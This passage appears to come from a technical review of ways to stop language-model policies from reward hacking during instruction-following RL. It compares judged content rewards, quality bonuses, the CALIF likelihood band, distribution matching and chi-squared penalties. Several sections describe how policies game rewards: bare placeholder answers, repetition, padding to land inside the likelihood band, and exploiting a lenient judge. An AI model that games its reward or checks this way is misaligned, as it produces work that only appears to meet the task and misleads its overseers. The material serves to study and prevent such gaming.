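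Goldstein and colleagues put the content into the reward itself. Their training set, LIFT-Train, has 34,258 tasks, each asking for a document on some topic. Most tasks come with an outline and attach their requirements to single sections. In a task about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must discuss what the championships mean to the sport worldwide, trace their origins, use "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A program checks the language and the word count. A judge, the language model Gemma-4-31B, checks the other two requirements one at a time. It rates each from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as a pass. The reward for a task with an outline is

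0.1 · (share of structure checks passed) + 0.9 · (share of all other requirements met)

The structure checks cover the headings and whether each section contains a paragraph.

Goldstein and colleagues expect a response to score close to zero if it meets every formatting constraint but isn't a meaningful document. This is too optimistic, because the 90% also includes the checks on language and word counts. If every section had two of these checks and two content requirements, as in the ice hockey example, German filler under the right headings could score 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. It could not score 1, though, so a response that also has the right content still gets a larger weight in training.

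Answer lengths did not collapse, unlike in the IFTrain run. The table compares the two runs on Qwen2.5-7B at step 180, showing the change in points from the untrained model.

| Benchmark | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

The gain on LIFT-Bench is large, but that benchmark uses the same scoring function and judge as the reward, so the gain shows that the policy can earn the reward on new topics, not that people would prefer its documents. The gains on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are small enough to be due to chance. LIFT-Train also leaves out the kinds of constraint found in IFTrain, so the run can't show whether scoring content would have preserved the 16 points on IFBench.

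Another problem with the comparison is that LIFT-Train asks for whole documents, which could keep answers long whatever the reward. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on tasks without outlines, where the requirements apply to the whole response, as in IFTrain. Answer lengths stayed healthy there too. However, these tasks ask for documents on Wikipedia subjects, while IFTrain's requests come from real chatbot conversations. A cleaner test would be to train twice on the same prompts, with and without the judged requirements in the reward.

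The judge's mistakes matter more in a reward than in an evaluation, and this judge accepted more than half of the answers that human annotators had rejected. If its mistakes were random, good answers would still receive a higher reward on average. But if it always accepted fluent generalities that never address the requirement, training could produce a policy that writes only these and receives as much reward as one that addresses the requirement. The judge also adds computation, since it must assess up to 28 requirements per document in the densest tasks.

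### Adding a general quality score

Pyatkin and colleagues kept the IFTrain checks and added a reward model. Responses that pass the checks get a bonus or a penalty based on the reward model's score for overall quality. A reward model is easier to add to an existing run than new tasks with their own content requirements. Goldstein and colleagues object that an overall quality score doesn't distinguish doing the task from following the constraint.

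Yoon and colleagues tested a version with a language model as the judge. If v is the share of constraints satisfied, s the judge's score and τ the judge's average score on the training data, the reward is

- v + α, if v > 0 and s > τ
- v, otherwise

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the effect of the bonus depends on the other rewards in the group as well as on α. With α at 0.1, a group of two good passes, two thin passes and four failures has rewards of 1.1, 1.0 and 0, which GRPO turns into weights of 1.09, 0.90 and −1.00. The thin passes are reinforced almost as strongly as the good ones. Once all eight outputs pass, with four good and four thin, the good passes get a weight of +1 and the thin ones −1, however small α is. The bonus therefore has most of its effect after the policy has learned to satisfy the constraint.

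A stricter design would give 0 to any response that fails the quality check. In the first group, the good passes would then have weights of 1.73 and all other responses −0.58, so training would make thin passes less likely from the start. But a prompt would give no signal until some response passed both checks.

Either way, the policy has a new target to exploit. A judge that scores for depth may reward padding, and a reward model may have biases that nobody has noticed. Guo and colleagues' check on the intent of a request only about halved the hack rate. It is safer to measure quality with a judge and instructions that differ from those used in the reward.

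### Rewarding likelihood within a band

Because paying directly for a response's likelihood given the request alone had led to repetition, Yoon and colleagues pay a bonus only within a band. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), has three steps:

1. Before training, sample two responses from the reference model, one to the full prompt and one to the request without its constraints.
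2. Compute the average log-probability per token of each response, given the request alone. Call these ℓ₀ and ℓ₁.
3. During training, compute the same average, ℓ, for each of the policy's responses.

The reward is then

- v, if ℓ < ℓ₀
- v + α if v > 0, and 0 if v = 0, when ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁
- 0, if ℓ > ℓ₁

The lower bound, ℓ₀, is the level the reference model reaches while trying to follow the constraint. The upper bound, ℓ₁, is its level when it answers freely, and anything more predictable than that is suspect. If ℓ₀ is above ℓ₁, there is no band, and the response earns v up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

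Suppose that ℓ₀ is −1.6, ℓ₁ is −0.9 and α is 0.1. A full answer that passes with an average of −1.2 gets a reward of 1.1. "Config", at −6, gets 1.0, and a repeated phrase at −0.3 gets 0. Because "Config" keeps the whole reward for meeting the constraint, training discourages it only when better passing answers get higher rewards. GRPO's rescaling can make the effect of that difference large. This may be why CALIF preserved quality at every α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

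They also removed each bound in turn. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench.

| Reward | Pass rate | Quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct payment for likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
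| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, "config" earns the same bonus as a full answer, so the result is close to training on the constraints alone. Without the upper bound, highly predictable text also earns the bonus, and answers become longer and worse. The exact position of the bounds matters less. When Yoon and colleagues estimated them from eight samples each and adjusted the band slightly, quality was 4.04 with the narrower band and 4.00 with the wider one.

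Over five training runs, CALIF raised the average pass rate by 7.7 points, less than the 18.0 points gained by training on the constraints alone. Average quality rose from 4.51 to 4.59 with CALIF but fell to 2.96 without it. Among prompts that the policy failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 without it. However, the two sets of prompts differ, and those that the policy passed only after training on the constraints alone may be harder to answer well.

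The results also held on benchmarks with broader criteria. CALIF improved on the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, while plain IF-RLVR did so in 14. On AdvancedIF, Qwen3-1.7B met every criterion in 18.1% of its responses before training, 12.4% after IF-RLVR and 19.3% after CALIF.

The next table compares CALIF with the judge-based bonus. The judge was either the untrained policy itself or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

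| Model | Source of the bonus | IFBench pass rate | Quality | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 32.9% |
| | Itself as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 30.2% |
| | Larger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 | 46.2% |
| | Itself as judge | 39.3% | 5.23 | 44.2% |
| | Larger judge | 41.0% | 5.32 | 46.9% |

CALIF had the higher pass rate in all four comparisons, and the judges led to higher quality in three. The quality ratings are somewhat biased toward the judges, since GPT-5.6 Sol followed the same instructions in the evaluation as the judges did in training. CALIF also requires fewer computing resources. It needs at most one more pass through the reference model for each response, whereas a judge must generate a score and may need a 30-billion-parameter model in memory.

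A policy could game the band as well. For example, a thin answer of 10 tokens at −6 each, padded with 60 tokens of repetition at −0.3, averages −1.11. That is inside the band from −1.6 to −0.9, so the padded answer gets the bonus. This doesn't seem to have happened in the CALIF run, where the share of unique two-token sequences in responses was 70%, close to the 71% before training, but it might in a longer run. The method also depends on the reference model answering the request well, and it can't distinguish a true answer from an equally fluent false one.

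In the GPT-2 example, a band around the ridge sentence's average log-probability would exclude one failure, the repeated "amazing", but admit the other, the committee sentence, whose average is almost the same. A lower limit on the log-probability of the word "amazing" would work better, because the ridge and committee sentences differ far more on that measure.

### Matching a target distribution

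Changing the objective makes sense when most passing texts are good but training loses most of them. A KL penalty already aims for a sensible distribution in principle, but it barely notices when the policy drops half its subjects. Khalifa and colleagues train towards the filtered model instead, with a divergence that does notice. Their method has five steps:

1. Give each text the score P(x) = π₀(x) · b(x), where b(x) is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. These scores add up to Z, the reference model's pass rate, and dividing by Z gives the filtered model p.
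2. Aim to minimise KL(p ‖ π), which means raising the average log-probability that the policy gives to texts drawn from p.
3. Draw texts from a proposal q, since drawing from p takes about 1,000 attempts per text. At first q is the reference model.
4. For each text, move the parameters by α · P(x)/q(x) · ∇ log π(x). The importance weight P(x)/q(x) corrects for having drawn from q instead of p.
5. Estimate from time to time whether the policy is now closer to p than q is. If so, replace q with the current policy.

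While q is still the reference model, the weight is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, as in REINFORCE without a baseline. When q is the policy, a passing text that has become 1,000 times as common as it was under GPT-2 has a weight of 0.001, and one that is 5,000 times as common has a weight of 0.0002. REINFORCE still gives both a weight of 1.

The imaginary policy with one logit per text shows what this achieves. Text i contributes π₀(i) · b(i) to its own expected update, and the term −π_i, which applies to every sample, contributes −π_i Z. Since π₀(i) · b(i) equals Z p_i, the total is

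Δθ_i = α · Z · (p_i − π_i)

Each text moves towards its target probability and stops there. In the example with 96 passing texts, the target is 5% for the most common text and 1% for each of the others. The most common text still rises fastest, but it levels off at 5% while the others catch up, whereas under REINFORCE it took 99.9% of the passes.

Khalifa and colleagues ran the method on "US", "Paris" and "Vampire" with and without replacing the proposal (step 5). It converged much faster with the replacement, and the difference was largest for the rarest words.

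Across the 17 rules, the method gave the lowest divergence from GPT-2 and the best variety overall. With the "very positive" classifier, the penalised run had collapsed onto two newspaper notices. Under this method, each printed sample appeared only once, including "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable".

Its weakness is that some texts still fail the rule, although the average pass rate on the 17 rules was still rising when training stopped. For an experiment that gives a better idea of the shortfall, Khalifa and colleagues took a GPT-2 that writes short biographies and required every biography to be about a given field and half of them to be about women.

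| Field | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

The rarer the field was at the start, the lower its final pass rate. A fixed reward that scores one text at a time can't express the requirement that half the biographies be about women, because that is a property of the whole set. Distribution matching handles it by multiplying the target weight of every biography about a woman by a constant. If this is the only requirement, a constant of about 12.5 raises the share of women from 7.4% to 50%. The author of the word rule could use the same method to limit the share of texts that end in "amazing".

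Among texts that pass the scorer, the filtered model and the penalised optimum both have the same share of bad texts as the reference model, 5% in the running example. The two kinds of repair can be combined by adding checks to b(x). A check that rejects nine in ten of the bad texts and none of the good ones lowers the share of bad texts from 5% to about 0.5%.

### Reducing the noise

Importance weights vary widely, which makes the updates noisy. Korbak and colleagues adapted the baseline from REINFORCE to reduce the noise. The average weight, P(x)/π(x), over texts sampled from the policy equals Z, the sum of P(x) over all texts, so they subtract Z from each weight. The average reward in REINFORCE has to be re-estimated as the policy changes, but Z stays the same, so every sample drawn during training can help estimate it.

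The table shows the effect when q equals the policy. The last two columns are divided by Z, and the REINFORCE column assumes a 50% pass rate.

| Sampled text | REINFORCE with a baseline | Distribution matching | Distribution matching with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, at half its target probability | +0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| Passes, at its target probability | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Passes, at ten times its target probability | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
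| Fails | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

With the baseline, an overused text loses probability when the policy samples it, even though it passes. Failures now have a direct effect too, which they didn't before. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but each batch gives a better estimate of it.

Korbak and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including "amazing". With the baseline, the policy reached a pass rate of 50% after about 1 million samples in batches of 256 texts, and after about 4 million in batches of 2,048. Without the baseline, the run with batches of 256 never reached 50%. Distribution matching had much larger batches in the 17 GPT-2 runs that compared it with the KL penalty, so the original method might have looked much worse at equal batch sizes. On the six rules that every text had to satisfy, the version with the baseline had a slightly higher pass rate than the original and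 stayed closer to the filtered model.

Korbak's thesis extends the method to models with prompts and applies it to translation, summarisation and code. Each prompt then has its own filtered model and its own Z. This is a serious obstacle for hard constraints. If the reference model satisfies the constraint only once in 1,000 attempts on a given prompt, a handful of samples gives almost no information about Z.

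### Other divergences

Jensen–Shannon divergence, an alternative to KL divergence, compares each of two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the two results. It can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so no single error dominates it. Of the two policies discussed earlier, the one that writes about travel and almost never about films has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.22 from the target. The one that covers both but omits "amazing" in 20% of its texts has a divergence of 0.07, lower by a factor of 3. KL(p ‖ π) is also lower for the second policy, but by a factor of nearly 30.

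Another option is to keep the penalty and replace the KL divergence in it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x)²/π₀(x) − 1

If a policy makes a text k times as common, that text counts as ln k in the average for the KL divergence but as k in the average here. The table shows both penalties for the word rule, calculated from the earlier probabilities.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Score with KL, β = 0.001 | Score with χ², β = 0.00001 |
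|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 6.9 | 999 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Word always last | 10.1 | 25,000 | 0.990 | 0.750 |
| "Amazing" 25 times | 18.7 | 130 million | 0.981 | About −1,300 |

The KL and chi-squared penalties reduce the good policy's reward by about the same amount, but the KL penalty hardly separates that policy from the shortcuts. The chi-squared penalty removes a quarter of the "always last" policy's reward and makes the repeated string unviable.

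A χ² penalty also blocks many of the heavy-tailed constructions that defeat a KL penalty. Raising the chance of an extreme reward from one in a billion to 1% adds only 0.15 nats of KL divergence, but it adds 100,000 to χ². In general, the average reward can't rise by more than the square root of the product of χ² and the reward's variance under the reference model. If that variance is finite, a large gain in reward requires a large χ².

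The weight must be chosen even more carefully than β is with KL. The smallest χ² at a perfect pass rate is 1/A − 1, which is 999 for "amazing" but about 16,700 for "amusing", so a weight that suits one word may be far too strong for another. Sample estimates of χ² would also be very noisy, because a few texts with enormous ratios dominate the average. The figures in the table are for exact policies, and a training run might not come close to them.

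### Repairs that need little or no training

Stopping early is the simplest repair. It works when the policy learns to pass with good outputs before it learns shortcuts, as it did in the first half of the logic-puzzle run. In the GPT-2 example with 25 identical positions, 70% of the passing texts use "amazing" exactly once at a pass rate of 50%, but only 17% do at 95%. But early stopping doesn't improve where the word goes, and choosing when to stop requires a measure of quality as well as the pass rate.

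A policy that passes half the time may be good enough, because a program can run the scorer on finished texts and keep drawing until one passes. At a pass rate of 50%, this takes two attempts on average. This approach suits distribution matching particularly well, because if the policy keeps the right proportions among its passing texts, discarding the failures gives exactly the filtered model's distribution.

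The same approach can make training unnecessary. Khalifa and colleagues took about 48 hours to sample a million texts from GPT-2, of which 4,600 contained "amazing". Someone who wants only a few thousand such texts could stop there. For someone who wants more, the model fine-tuned on these texts produces each additional one in about 1.8 attempts, instead of several hundred.

Sampling the untrained Qwen3-1.7B eight times per prompt would produce a passing answer for at most 87% of IFBench's instruction-following prompts. This limit assumes that every prompt has the same 22% chance of passing per attempt, and the true figure would be lower because some constraints are much harder than others. Discarding failures also leaves thin answers as common as they are in the reference model's output, and it requires a checker for every constraint that users might write.

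A program can also enforce the rule while the model writes. To ban commas, it can set the probability of a comma to 0 at each step. A required word is harder to enforce. The crudest method waits until the last token and inserts "amazing" if it is still missing, which produces the committee sentence. The exact method multiplies the probability of each possible next token by V(opening with that token)/V(opening), where V(opening) is the chance that the reference model eventually passes if it continues from that opening. This reproduces the filtered model, but nobody knows V for a real model. Khalifa and colleagues note that methods that approximate it token by token need a heavy search and make the text less fluent.

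They also compared distribution matching with PPLM, a method that adjusts GPT-2's internal state during generation. When the goal was negative sentiment, 51% of texts from distribution matching succeeded, compared with 14% from PPLM. For positive sentiment, the figures were 56% and 52%. Some PPLM samples broke down into strings of commas or repeated fragments, so a method without fine-tuning can still produce degenerate text.

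### From diagnosis to repair

The table suggests a first repair for each common failure, together with the main thing that can go wrong with it.

| What the outputs show | First repair to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Bare or thin answers, though the reference model answers well | A likelihood band, or content requirements in the reward | A smaller gain in pass rate |
| Thin answers that the reference model also gives | Content requirements with a judge | Answers that exploit the judge's mistakes |
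| Repetition where the scorer pays for every use | A reward for the first use only | Repetition from other causes |
| Repetition under a 0/1 rule | Early stopping, then an upper limit on likelihood | Thin answers padded to fit the limit |
| A few good texts, over and over | Distribution matching with a baseline | Texts that still fail the rule |
| The word tacked on | A lower limit on the word's own log-probability | Rejection of unusual but good uses, such as the allotment poem |
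| Copied placeholders | A check on the intent of the request | Shortcuts that no trap covers |
| A pass rate that never rises | Fine-tuning on filtered reference texts first | Memorised examples |
| A usable pass rate before any training | Repeated sampling, discarding the failures | Prompts on which the model never passes |
| A constraint that leaves no room for a good answer | A different constraint | Similar prompts elsewhere in the training data |
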